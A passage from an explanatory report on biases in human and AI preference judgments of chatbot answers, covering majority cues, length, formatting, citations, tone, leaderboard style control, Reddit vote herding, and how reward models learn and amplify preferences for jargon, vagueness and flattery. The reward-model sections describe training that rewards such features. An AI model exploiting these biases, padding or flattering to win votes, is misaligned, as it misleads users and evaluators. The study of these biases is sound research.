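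The gap between the two follow rates is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if different workers took part in the two experiments. The gap would remain statistically significant unless r was above about 0.56. These margins are probably a little too narrow, because three workers judged each set of pairs and an easy pair would have been easy for all of them.

Koo and colleagues claim a 5% margin of error for their sample. That is correct for a simple random sample of 375 of the 5,250 possible pairs, but they first chose 25 questions and then took 15 pairs from each. The margin also accounts only for chance in which pairs they drew, so it would be the same if one person had judged all 375.

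McNemar's test also needs a correction for repeated results from one person. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes the problem in a medical survey where patients and their relatives answered several questions each, and warns that the ordinary test would understate the uncertainty. It uses a version by Durkalski and colleagues that treats each patient and relative as one unit. In a cue experiment the unit would be the worker. If d is a worker's follow rate minus the same worker's oppose rate, the statistic is

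χ² = (sum of all the d values)² / (sum of all the squared d values)

A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Each worker now counts once, however many pairs they judged. If 22 workers always followed the majority note and 53 chose at random, χ² would be about 20. For the irrelevant sentence, χ² would be about 8 if 10 workers always followed the cue and 65 chose at random. Both results would be significant, even though most workers had ignored the cue.

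Recent tests of AI systems use similar methods. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* audits five language models on the same 100 questions about orthodontics. It compares the models with McNemar tests and reports how strongly results for the same question are correlated. Koo and colleagues tested significance only for the AI models' position bias, not for any of the workers' results.

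### What the design can't show

No worker saw the pairs used for the majority note in the same layout without a note. We can therefore estimate how much the votes change when the note moves from one answer to the other, but not how workers would have voted without it. Suppose answer A gets 80% of the votes when the note is on A and 40% when it is on B, a net effect of 0.40. The note could have helped both answers equally, if A would have received 60% without it, or helped only B, if A would have received 80%.

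The lack of a no-cue group is a bigger problem for the irrelevant sentence, which might make workers' votes less accurate without drawing them to either system. Suppose that, as in the earlier dilution example, it reduces the better answer's share of the votes from 70% to 60% wherever it appears. If the two votes are independent, the follow and oppose rates both rise from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The net effect is zero, even though the votes are less accurate. Some of the published 35% could come from this kind of distraction, and even the oppose rate wouldn't reveal it without a comparison group.

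When the same worker sees both versions of a pair, repeating a remembered first choice looks the same as having a firm preference. The net effect accurately describes how these workers voted, but it understates the note's influence on people seeing the pair for the first time. If workers copied their earlier choice in 20% of pairs and all pairs were otherwise alike, the 47% follow rate would imply a net effect of about 0.43 in this experiment and about 0.53 for fresh votes. Workers who noticed that the notes contradicted each other were probably also less influenced by them.

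The study's main conclusion about the workers is still plausible, because the majority note has the larger estimated effect in every row of the table. The order would be reversed only if workers opposed the note at least 12 percentage points more often than they opposed the irrelevant sentence. That could happen if a claim about popularity annoys people more than a remark about fruit does, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

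The existing data would be enough to settle the matter. To calculate the follow rate, Koo and colleagues needed both of each worker's votes on every pair, and the same records would give the oppose rate and show how much workers differed. With each worker's two rates, anyone could replace the assumed correlation of 0.2 with a measured one and run the corrected McNemar test.

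## Which features of the answers themselves sway raters?

Raters tend to choose answers that are longer, more cheerful or better formatted, or that have more citations. It is hard to tell how much of this is bias, because each can also make an answer better, as with the longer of the two answers about Sartre.

Researchers can test whether a feature sways raters by editing answers so that only that feature changes. They can also collect thousands of ordinary votes on unedited answers and estimate how strongly the feature predicts the winner. Editing gives better evidence about causes, but the largest studies of human raters use ordinary votes.

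### Editing the answers

Formatting is fairly easy to edit. A recipe has the same steps as a numbered list or as a paragraph. In a cue-swap design with formatting as the cue, a researcher could show one recipe as a list and a different recipe as a paragraph, then swap the formats.

The effect of length is harder to isolate because a researcher who lengthens an answer has to add either new information or padding. Adding padding is a fair way to test whether raters reward length for its own sake, but it shows little about how they judge answers that are long because they contain more information.

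Researchers can also insert known flaws into answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created deliberately flawed AI answers and studied how crowd workers, experts and AI models compared them. They report a worrying leniency towards answers with factual errors. Because they planned the flaws, they knew what was wrong with each answer, which researchers who study ordinary votes seldom know.

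### Adjusting the votes

The usual method for ordinary votes is to add terms to the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena did for the advantage of being on the left. With k features, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ1z1 + … + γkzk)))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length, and each γ measures how strongly that difference predicts the vote. The software estimates the γs together with the models' strengths. If a γ is zero, the feature does not help predict the vote once the strengths are taken into account.

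LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the best-known version, called style control. It has four features: the length of the answer in tokens, and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For each one, LMSYS calculates

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

and then rescales the result. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

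The estimated γ for length was 0.249. If the differences were rescaled to standard deviations, as is usual, then an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. In the earlier example, model A had a strength of 1.2 and model B 0.8, so A won 60% of the votes. If B's answer were one standard deviation longer, A's chance of winning would fall to 1/(1 + exp(−(0.4 − 0.249))), or about 54%.

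This method works only because a model's answers vary in length. If each model's answers were all the same length, the regression could barely separate a model's strength from its wordiness, because the two would always appear together. The estimate of γ therefore comes mostly from comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones.

Those answers may also differ in quality. Suppose a model writes more about subjects it knows well, and raters care only about accuracy. Its longer answers would win more often, so γ would be positive even though no rater cared about length. If the model instead rambled when it knew little, γ could be too low.

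### Length and formatting

LMSYS ran the regression with both kinds of feature and with each kind alone. The table gives the coefficients.

| Feature | Length and formatting together | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.056 | |

Without a term for length, lists appear to matter more than three times as much. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length could likewise be too high if long answers tend to be more complete or more accurate. LMSYS acknowledged that some features, such as step-by-step reasoning, may make an answer both longer and better.

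Style control changed some models' rankings substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The latest version of ChatGPT stayed first. Many models had similar scores, so a small change could move a model several places.

These figures come from 2024, but later votes show similar preferences. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published by LMArena (now called Arena), covers votes from April to July 2025 and describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. The ranking software that LMArena later released includes the style terms, and Arena still lists style control among its methods.

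The effect of length depends on the question. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. The length coefficient was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for questions that asked for a simple fact. An answer one standard deviation longer would therefore beat an otherwise equal rival about 58% of the time overall and 54% on factual questions. Someone asking when a shop closes presumably has less use for a long answer than someone asking for a market analysis.

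Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard where longer answers won more often. People use a chatbot as they normally would, and the site occasionally asks them to compare its reply with one from another model. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, so they combine any preference for length with differences between the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote long answers, dropped from first to fourth when Scale AI adjusted the ranking for length alone, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from fifth to tenth.

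Scale AI also adjusted for Markdown, the notation that chat websites turn into headings, lists and bold text. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, did not use it consistently, and Scale AI showed their answers without reformatting them. Adjusting for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth, but applying all the adjustments together returned it to ninth.

Not all raters favour longer answers. The crowd workers in Koo and colleagues' study chose longer and shorter answers almost equally often, although answers were limited to about 100 words. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two collections of scientific questions with much longer answers. SciArena contains 12,249 usable comparisons between answers from 23 models, judged by 102 researchers. ResearchQA supplied only 169, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by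 31 PhD-level annotators.

Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which extends the regression above:

log-odds of choosing A = β1x1 + … + βkxk + u

The xs are differences between the answers, measured in standard deviations, and the βs are their average effects. The last term, u, allows for differences between groups, such as subjects or the models that wrote the answers. Hou and colleagues converted each β into a change in the chance of choosing A.

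In SciArena, an answer one standard deviation longer was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference that was not statistically different from zero. In ResearchQA, it was 21.4 points more likely. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators, collection methods and answers may explain the contrast.

In the SciArena regression, u included a term for each AI model, but in the ResearchQA regression it covered only the scientific field. The ResearchQA regression therefore didn't account for which of the two models wrote an answer. If one model wrote longer answers and was also better, its advantage would appear as an effect of length. The 21.4 points may include some of the difference in quality between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

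Hou and colleagues also had four AI models judge the SciArena pairs. Three favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation. Replacing the researchers with these models would have introduced a preference for length that the researchers did not show.

### Slow answers

Scale AI found that people also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Both answers appear word by word, so users can see which model is slower. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

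The slower answers may really have been better. Some models spend extra time reasoning before they reply. In Scale AI's data, Claude models with extended reasoning beat the same models without it on difficult questions, though not consistently on easier ones. If extra reasoning makes an answer both slower and better, adjusting for the delay removes some of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning dropped from second to seventh when Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone.

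The same risk applies to length. A thorough answer needs more words than a superficial one, so an analyst who subtracts the whole effect of length may also subtract some of the effect of thoroughness.

### Citations

A citation can help readers check a claim only if the source supports it. Raters who reward irrelevant citations are therefore unlikely to be rewarding a better answer, which makes such citations a cleaner test of bias than length.

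In Search Arena, answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. The coefficient was nearly the same for supporting citations (0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273). If these coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer.

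This is good evidence that answers with irrelevant citations win more often, but weaker evidence that raters can't tell irrelevant citations from supporting ones. With 800 votes, the margin of error on each coefficient is about ±0.14 at best. The margin on the difference between the two coefficients is about ±0.20 if the estimates are independent, so supporting citations could still help an answer noticeably more. Irrelevant citations may also be more common in answers that people like for other reasons, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

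In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. For some participants the links came from a web search about the answer, and for others from searches about other people's questions. The software generated the answer before adding the links, so the citations did not affect the text.

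People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The links appeared as small numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address, which they did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations.

Random and relevant citations both appear as a number in brackets, so participants can't tell them apart without checking the links. The lower trust in random citations therefore presumably came from people who checked at least one and became suspicious. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one.

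The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Ding and colleagues' test comparing zero, one and five citations treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction reduces the test statistic from 10.23 to about 3.7, which is still significant at the 5% level. If the correlation is 0.3, the statistic falls to about 2.8 and is no longer significant. Some people are more trusting than others, so a correlation of that size is plausible.

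Ding and colleagues also measured trust in one answer at a time. Citations could be more influential when a rater sees two answers side by side and notices that only one has them. But the rater may care more about which answer is clearer.

Experts seem to be more selective. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, which they measured with Shannon entropy. If p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source, the entropy is the sum of −p log2 p over all its sources. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2. An answer that cites one source five times and three others once each scores only about 1.55, even though it has twice as many citations.

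The table shows how much one standard deviation more of each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Age of sources | +0.7 (not significant) | Not measured |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

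In both collections, experts preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The effect of variety in SciArena is barely significant, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 3.51 points. The ResearchQA effects look larger but are much less certain because they come from few comparisons.

The negative effect of extra citations does not necessarily contradict Search Arena, because the two studies measured different things. Miroyan and colleagues estimated the effect of having more citations, while Hou and colleagues estimated that effect with the variety of sources held constant, which mostly means citing the same sources again. Readers might appreciate an additional source but dislike repeated citations of the same one.

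The raters also differed. Search Arena's voters were members of the public, while SciArena and ResearchQA used people with research training who had access to the sources. The ResearchQA annotators tended to reject answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The type of source also mattered to Search Arena's voters. Citing Wikipedia had a coefficient of −0.071, compared with 0.073 for technology websites such as Stack Overflow. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and found that they cited Wikipedia articles that were too broad or out of date for the question. One voter who asked about sports news preferred the answer that cited a news outlet. The pattern in these examples looks more like good judgment than prejudice against Wikipedia.

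Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each of the ResearchQA pairs, leaving the text alone. When they changed the publication years or scrambled the words in the titles, four AI judges became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer that answer. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles had a smaller effect, of 2 to 4 points. No human raters took part, but researchers could run the same experiment with people.

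### Tone

Arena extended style control to emojis and tone in an analysis it calls sentiment control. It used an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the chatbots' replies into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Adjusting for tone and style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7.

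Raters don't always prefer cheerful answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that many of these answers were written for users who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. Tone is part of the content in those cases, because a polite reply to "roast me" fails to do what the user asked.

These win rates don't separate tone from quality. A chatbot may sound cheerful when it can help and apologetic when it can't, in which case raters would prefer the cheerful answers for their usefulness. Arena's regression accounts for each model's average strength but not for this variation between a model's answers.

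A positive tone is different from a confident one. An answer can be cheerful but unsure ("Great question! I'm honestly not sure"), or it can confidently state the wrong date in a neutral tone. Arena's categories don't distinguish positivity from confidence, so they can't show whether raters mistake confidence for accuracy. Researchers could test this by keeping the facts the same and editing only the phrases that express certainty.

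### Is style part of quality?

People who run leaderboards often want to remove the effect of style. Scale AI says it wants to measure preferences for models' core capabilities, and LMSYS contrasts an accurate but terse model with a less accurate one that writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. A company choosing a model to extract dates from contracts, for example, has little reason to care how well it formats headings.

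Style is also easier to change than knowledge, because a one-line instruction can change a model's formatting but can't give a weak model a better grasp of medicine. Scale AI could have asked o3 to use Markdown but chose to show its normal output. Someone who reads the unadjusted ranking might therefore reject o3 over formatting that would have been easy to fix.

But many people read chatbots' answers themselves, and for them, presentation can be part of an answer's value. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve the writing in passages from research papers, then asked 20 experts to rate the originals and the revisions. Across 200 pairs, the experts generally found the revisions easier to understand and more exciting, even though they also expressed negative attitudes towards AI writing tools. If the revisions kept the meaning, these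 readers valued something other than the information.

This was a pilot study, and the revisions changed several things at once, so the ratings can't show which changes helped. In the larger set of 3,000 revised passages, GPT-3.5 tended to use longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. The ratings also measured whether a passage seemed understandable to the experts, not whether they had understood it.

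Search Arena provides some further evidence that raters prefer longer answers because they are more useful. The preference was less than half as strong for factual questions as for others, whereas it should be about equally strong if raters simply found long answers impressive. Miroyan and colleagues regard a vote as a sign that the answer suited the person who asked, not that it was objectively correct, since only that person knows exactly what they wanted.

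The disagreement is partly about what a ranking is for. An unadjusted ranking estimates which model people prefer as it is, while a style-controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (the version of the 2024 post that Arena now hosts), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang present style control as a way to see both effects, and they accept that how a model says something matters to people.

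The best default ranking for a leaderboard may depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chats.

Editing experiments can settle part of this dispute. Suppose moving a numbered list from one recipe to the other changes a recipe's share of the votes by ten points. The steps are the same, so the list must have caused the change. The voters could still be right to care about it, because a list may be easier to follow while cooking. Researchers could test this by having people cook from each version and counting their mistakes. If people who used the list made fewer mistakes, the voters had a good reason to prefer it.

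Raters can have a reason to prefer a feature that doesn't help them learn more, such as a cheerful tone they enjoy. Trusting an answer because of irrelevant citations, however, is a mistake, since those sources don't support it.

Editing answers could also improve the adjustment for length. Suppose model X's answers are one standard deviation longer than model Y's, and X wins 60% of the votes. Subtracting the full length coefficient of 0.249 reduces X's expected share to about 54%. If an experiment with padding found that length alone had a coefficient of only 0.10, subtracting that instead would leave X with about 58% and still credit X for any useful information that made its answers longer. The result would be approximate, because raters may respond differently to padding than to a chatbot's natural wordiness.

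## What do biased votes do to leaderboards and trained models?

A cue that appears at random beside either model's answer makes the two models look closer than they are. If it always appears beside the same model's answers, it moves that model up or down the leaderboard and can put a worse model ahead of a better one.

### One pair of models, four results

Leaderboards often express strength in Elo points, a scale from chess, instead of the s values in the Bradley–Terry formula. If model A wins a share p of its comparisons with model B, its lead in Elo points is

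400 × log10(p/(1 − p))

Suppose A's answers are better and A wins 60% of the time without a cue, a lead of about 70 rating points. If a cue is added and 37% of votes go to the cued answer regardless of quality, moving the cue from one answer to the other changes A's share by 37 percentage points. This matches one of the earlier estimates for the majority note in the study by Koo and colleagues.

In 100 comparisons, 63 votes still depend on the answers, and A gets 60% of those, or 37.8. The other 37 go to whichever answer has the cue. If each answer has the cue half the time, A gets another 18.5 votes, for a total of 56.3.

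| Where the cue appears | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60.0% | 70 |
| On either answer at random | 56.3% | 44 |
| Always on A | 74.8% | 189 |
| Always on B | 37.8% | −87 |

The order reverses in the last row. When 37% of votes follow the cue, this happens whenever the cue is on B in more than about two thirds of comparisons. If the cue is always on B, the order reverses once 17% of votes follow it. When the models are closer, fewer votes are needed. A model that truly wins 52% of comparisons leads by 14 points, and would fall behind if 4% of votes followed a cue that was always on its rival.

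A random cue doesn't change the order of the models if every model meets every other equally often, because it pulls all the win rates towards 50% in the same proportion. It does shrink the rating gaps between models, especially the large ones. A 90% win rate, which corresponds to a gap of 382 points, becomes 75.2%, or 193 points. Even a model that never loses on merit would win only 81.5% of the votes, so no two models could appear more than about 258 points apart.

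Arena found two biases in votes from ordinary chats. One favours the left-hand answer, and if the site chooses sides at random, it only narrows the gaps between models. The other favours the organisation whose model wrote the earlier turns. This could change the ranking, because it helps the organisations whose models people use most in those chats.

### Why more votes don't fix it

More votes make a leaderboard more reliable, as Arena tells its visitors, but only by reducing sampling error. For a win rate of 56%, the margin of error falls from about ±3 percentage points at 1,000 votes to about ±0.3 at 100,000. With a random cue, the result still settles at 56.3% instead of 60%. If the cue is always on B, the first 1,000 votes will usually put A's win rate between 35% and 41%, and further votes only make the wrong order look more certain.

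When the cue is random, A still wins more than half of its comparisons, so enough votes will show that it is ahead. This takes about two and a half times as many votes as without the cue.

A live tally is worse than a fixed cue because the votes themselves determine which model it favors. Suppose voters see which of two models is ahead, and see nothing when the count is level. When there is a leader, 37% of votes simply follow it. All other votes go to A, the better model, 60% of the time. Once A is one vote ahead, the chance that the count becomes level again is 0.252/0.748, or 34%. If B is one vote ahead, the chance is 0.378/0.622, or 61%. So from each level count, A takes a permanent lead with probability 0.6 × 0.663 = 0.398, and B does so with probability 0.4 × 0.392 = 0.157. The worse model, B, ends up permanently ahead in 0.157/(0.398 + 0.157), or about 28%, of such contests.

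That figure is probably too high for real voters, because the crowd workers in Eickhoff's experiments largely ignored tallies that were close to even. But without the tally, the long-run figure would be zero.

### What voters see on Arena

Visitors to Arena vote before they see the models' names, which hides most cues tied to a particular model. Neither Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* nor the site's FAQ mentions a rank or vote count on the voting screen, so voters there probably don't directly see what the majority prefers.

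Bandwagon bias may affect some Arena voters indirectly. The rankings are public, and a regular visitor may recognise a model from its style and remember that it is near the top. Arena has no obvious way to detect this.

In Arena's Side by Side section, visitors choose two models by name. Arena excludes these votes from the leaderboard but keeps them for research. Someone who knows that one of the models leads the ranking has in effect seen a majority cue, so researchers would be wise to keep these votes separate from the anonymous ones.

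It is uncertain how much model names sway people. Koo and colleagues tested real names only on AI judges because they thought people were unlikely to be affected. When the order of the two answers was swapped, GPT-4 chose the same position both times in 23% of pairs with anonymous systems and 79% with named ones. Choosing the same position both times means choosing each model once, so in those pairs the names didn't make GPT-4 consistently favor one model, and their effect was closer to that of a random cue.

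### Votes from forums

Unlike Arena's visitors, people who vote on Reddit comments can usually see the current score. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues used such votes to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), intended for training reward models and evaluating generated text. It contains 385,563 preferences between pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to the law. People wrote all of the comments, so the votes reflect preferences between human answers, not AI ones.

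A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Older comments tend to have higher scores because more people have seen them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the newer comment has the higher score. If a comment posted at noon outscores one posted at nine that morning, its lead can't be due to a longer time on the page.

This rule also gives some protection against herding, because the older comment usually had a head start in visible votes and the newer one had to overtake it despite that. But once the newer comment is ahead, voters who follow the score will widen its lead. A few lucky upvotes in its first minutes could also prompt later voters to follow them.

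The Stanford researchers warn that people who voted independently might have produced different preferences, citing a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues that found a high score attracts more upvotes. They don't estimate how many preferences would have differed.

Herding also makes a preference look stronger than it is. The Stanford researchers recommend using only pairs with a large ratio between the two scores, since these give a clearer training signal. *VPO* (2024) describes a training method that uses the scores to set how strongly a model should prefer one comment over the other. As a simplified example, suppose this target strength is the winner's share of the combined score. Two comments with 20 and 10 points give a target of 67%. If the leader then gains 20 more points from people who are only copying the crowd, the target rises to 80%.

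Researchers are still building and using collections of this kind. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* adds votes from Stack Exchange, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses preferences from both Reddit and Stack Exchange. The largest collection, from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), contains 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts. The judgments include upvotes on Reddit stories and jokes, as well as the decisions of editors and prize juries.

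Spangher and colleagues measured how much of each preference a program could check, how much a written rubric could capture, and how much more a model could predict after training on the texts themselves. This additional share was larger in fields where more people took part in the judgment, with a correlation of 0.46. They see this as consistent with knowledge that large groups share but can't easily put into words.

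Herding could contribute to the same pattern if early voters prefer a certain kind of joke and everyone else follows them. A model can then learn the early voters' preference from the text, and that preference will look like the taste of the whole crowd. But if luck decides which joke gets the first upvotes, nothing in the text will predict the winner, and the effect will look like noise.

### What reward models learn from raters

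LMArena has told its users that their preferences already affect how developers train models. Preferences can do this through a reward model, which usually uses the same formula as the leaderboard but scores each answer instead of estimating each model's strength. If raters tend to choose answers with a certain feature, a reward model can fit their votes better by giving those answers higher scores.

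In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so both versions contained any side effects of rewriting. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged every pair.

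The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the rate varied widely by feature. It was only 12.6% for lists, because people liked them about as much as the models did, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. A reward model's preference for lists may therefore accurately reflect its raters' taste, but a preference for vague answers does not.

All four reward models had learned from the same collection of preferences, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of the models' biases. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

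Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training can magnify small imbalances in the data. This may be partly because they counted which answer scored higher and ignored the margin. To reproduce a 54.4% preference for jargon, a reward model needs to add only ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, to the score of an answer with jargon. If two answers are otherwise equal, that bonus makes the one with jargon score higher every time, so a model that had learned the 54.4% preference perfectly could still favour jargon in 100% of such pairs.

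Developers train chatbots to produce answers with high scores, so if raters slightly prefer jargon, the training rewards using it at every opportunity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this kind of training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the original data.

The link to the training data is plausible but not proven. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real expertise, and raters may have chosen those answers for the expertise. The rewriting separated jargon from expertise, which could explain why people rejected jargon in the experiment although raters had mildly favoured it in the training data. The collection also pools several datasets, so its labels may not reflect any one group's preferences.

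Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that changing the training data changes a reward model's preferences. They trained the reward models further on added examples in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery, though the models had not favored those features more than people did before the added training. To show that the imbalance in the original data caused the problem, they would have had to remove it and train new reward models from scratch.

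Other recent results suggest that reward models exaggerate some preferences but not others. One of the four AI judges that Hou and colleagues used, Skywork, was a trained reward model. Skywork was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations, while human experts were 3.5 points less likely. Skywork had almost no preference for length. It was not trained on these experts' votes, so the comparison shows that the judges' preferences differ, but not how either developed them.

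Reward models may also respond to the style of particular AI models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that this sensitivity was associated with about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked answers on average, and with 4% to 16% for individual models. The styles implicated include those of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which appear often in public preference data, including Arena's. If a reward model has learned to favour a familiar style, that style acts like a cue tied to one model, and rankings based on the reward model's scores could place that model too high.

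Researchers can use the votes themselves to test whether a reward model has overlearned style. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test made from Arena votes in which the losing answer was at least 30% longer than the winner and had at least as much formatting. A model that had learned to reward only length and formatting would get every pair wrong. A high score isn't enough to show good judgment, though, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right.

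### Can a reward model learn from a majority cue?

A reward model can detect length or jargon because they are in the text. Its input doesn't include the tally that influenced the voters, so it can't learn from their votes to follow majorities and can only learn about the answers that majorities happened to favour.

If the tally favours answers at random, the effect on a reward model is the same as on a leaderboard. A 60% preference looks like 56.3%, and the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.25. The reward model still ranks the better answer first, but it needs more data to learn which answer is better. If the tally tends to favour one type of answer, the reward model will overrate that type. For instance, short comments might attract the first votes because people finish reading them sooner. Herding would then exaggerate the crowd's preference for short comments,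 and a reward model could learn that exaggerated preference.

The effect of biased votes on trained models is inferred, because nobody seems to have compared reward models trained on votes about AI answers cast with and without a visible majority. The closest evidence is Eickhoff's finding that labels from workers who had seen a tally harmed one document-ranking program and barely affected another.

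The usual checks wouldn't reveal herding in the votes. The Stanford researchers trained a reward model, SteamSHP-XL, partly on their Reddit data and report 72.8% accuracy on test data. The Reddit preferences in that test came from the same public scores, so learning the herd's preferences would raise the model's accuracy. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes training pairs from the Stanford dataset and uses a smaller SteamSHP model to judge the trained systems. If herding has biased the votes, it could bias both the training and the judge in the same way, and the systems would appear to have improved.

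## How should a study test for these biases and prevent them?

Researchers can rarely tell from ordinary votes whether raters followed a cue, so they have to add one deliberately and see how the votes change. Koo and colleagues did this, but they had no matching group without a cue, showed each worker both versions of every pair, tested only one majority size and didn't report how often workers voted against the cue. A new experiment could fix all of these problems at a modest cost.

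### The recommended experiment

Researchers should first have a pilot group vote on a few hundred pairs of answers without any cues. They can then choose 60 of these pairs for the main experiment: 20 that split the pilot votes almost evenly, 20 in which about 70% of raters preferred one answer, and 20 in which about 90% did.

Some pairs should also have a known right choice, because the more popular answer isn't always the better one. For example, researchers could put a wrong date in one of two similar answers, then test whether raters are more likely to choose that answer when they see a note saying that most raters preferred it.

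Known gaps in quality also help identify careless raters. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose pairing answers from two different models, or two versions of one model. Because the two sources differ, a user's pattern of choices gives some indication of their reliability. Cai and Li use this to filter out poor data.

Each rater in the main experiment judges 20 of the 60 pairs. Researchers randomly split these 20 into two sets of ten, then show the pairs in a mixed order. The table shows how a cue would move between groups of raters.

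| Group | Ten of the pairs | The other ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | No cue | No cue |
| Cue group 1 | Cue on A | Cue on B |
| Cue group 2 | Cue on B | Cue on A |

A study should show every pair without a cue, with the cue on A, and with the cue on B, but each rater should see the pair only once. Otherwise, raters could repeat a remembered choice or notice that two cues about the same answers contradict each other. Researchers should also decide at random which answer in each pair to call A. If A were always the better answer, the cue's effect would be mixed up with the effect of quality.

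The computer should choose at random which answer goes on the left, separately for each vote, and record the placement. A rater who always clicks the left-hand button then adds noise but doesn't favour either answer.

The full experiment would need ten groups, because each cue that names one system needs two.

| What raters see beside the answers | Groups | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Shows how people vote without a cue |
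| "50% of people" prefer one system | 2 | Names a system without giving evidence for it |
| "65% of people" prefer one system | 2 | Tests a small majority |
| "85% of people" prefer one system | 2 | Tests a large majority |
| An irrelevant sentence about one system | 2 | Tests for a shift towards the system it names |
| The same sentence about both systems | 1 | Tests whether irrelevant text makes choices less accurate |

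The 50% note mentions a system but gives no reason to prefer it. If it changes as many votes as the 85% note, raters are responding to the name rather than the majority. If raters treat the majority as evidence, the 85% note should change more votes than the 65% note, and the 50% note should change hardly any.

The sentence about both systems is a placebo. It can't favour either one, so any difference between raters who see it and raters who see no cue comes from the extra text on the screen. If raters who see it choose the better answer less often, the text has diluted their judgment.

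### The statistical model

A mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate these influences together. For one rater's vote on one pair, it takes this form:

log-odds of choosing A = (β + δs)Δ + w + (κ + u)c + λℓ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The log-odds of choosing A in the pilot |
| s | 1 if there is any sentence beside the answers, otherwise 0 |
| w | How far this pair departs from what the pilot predicts |
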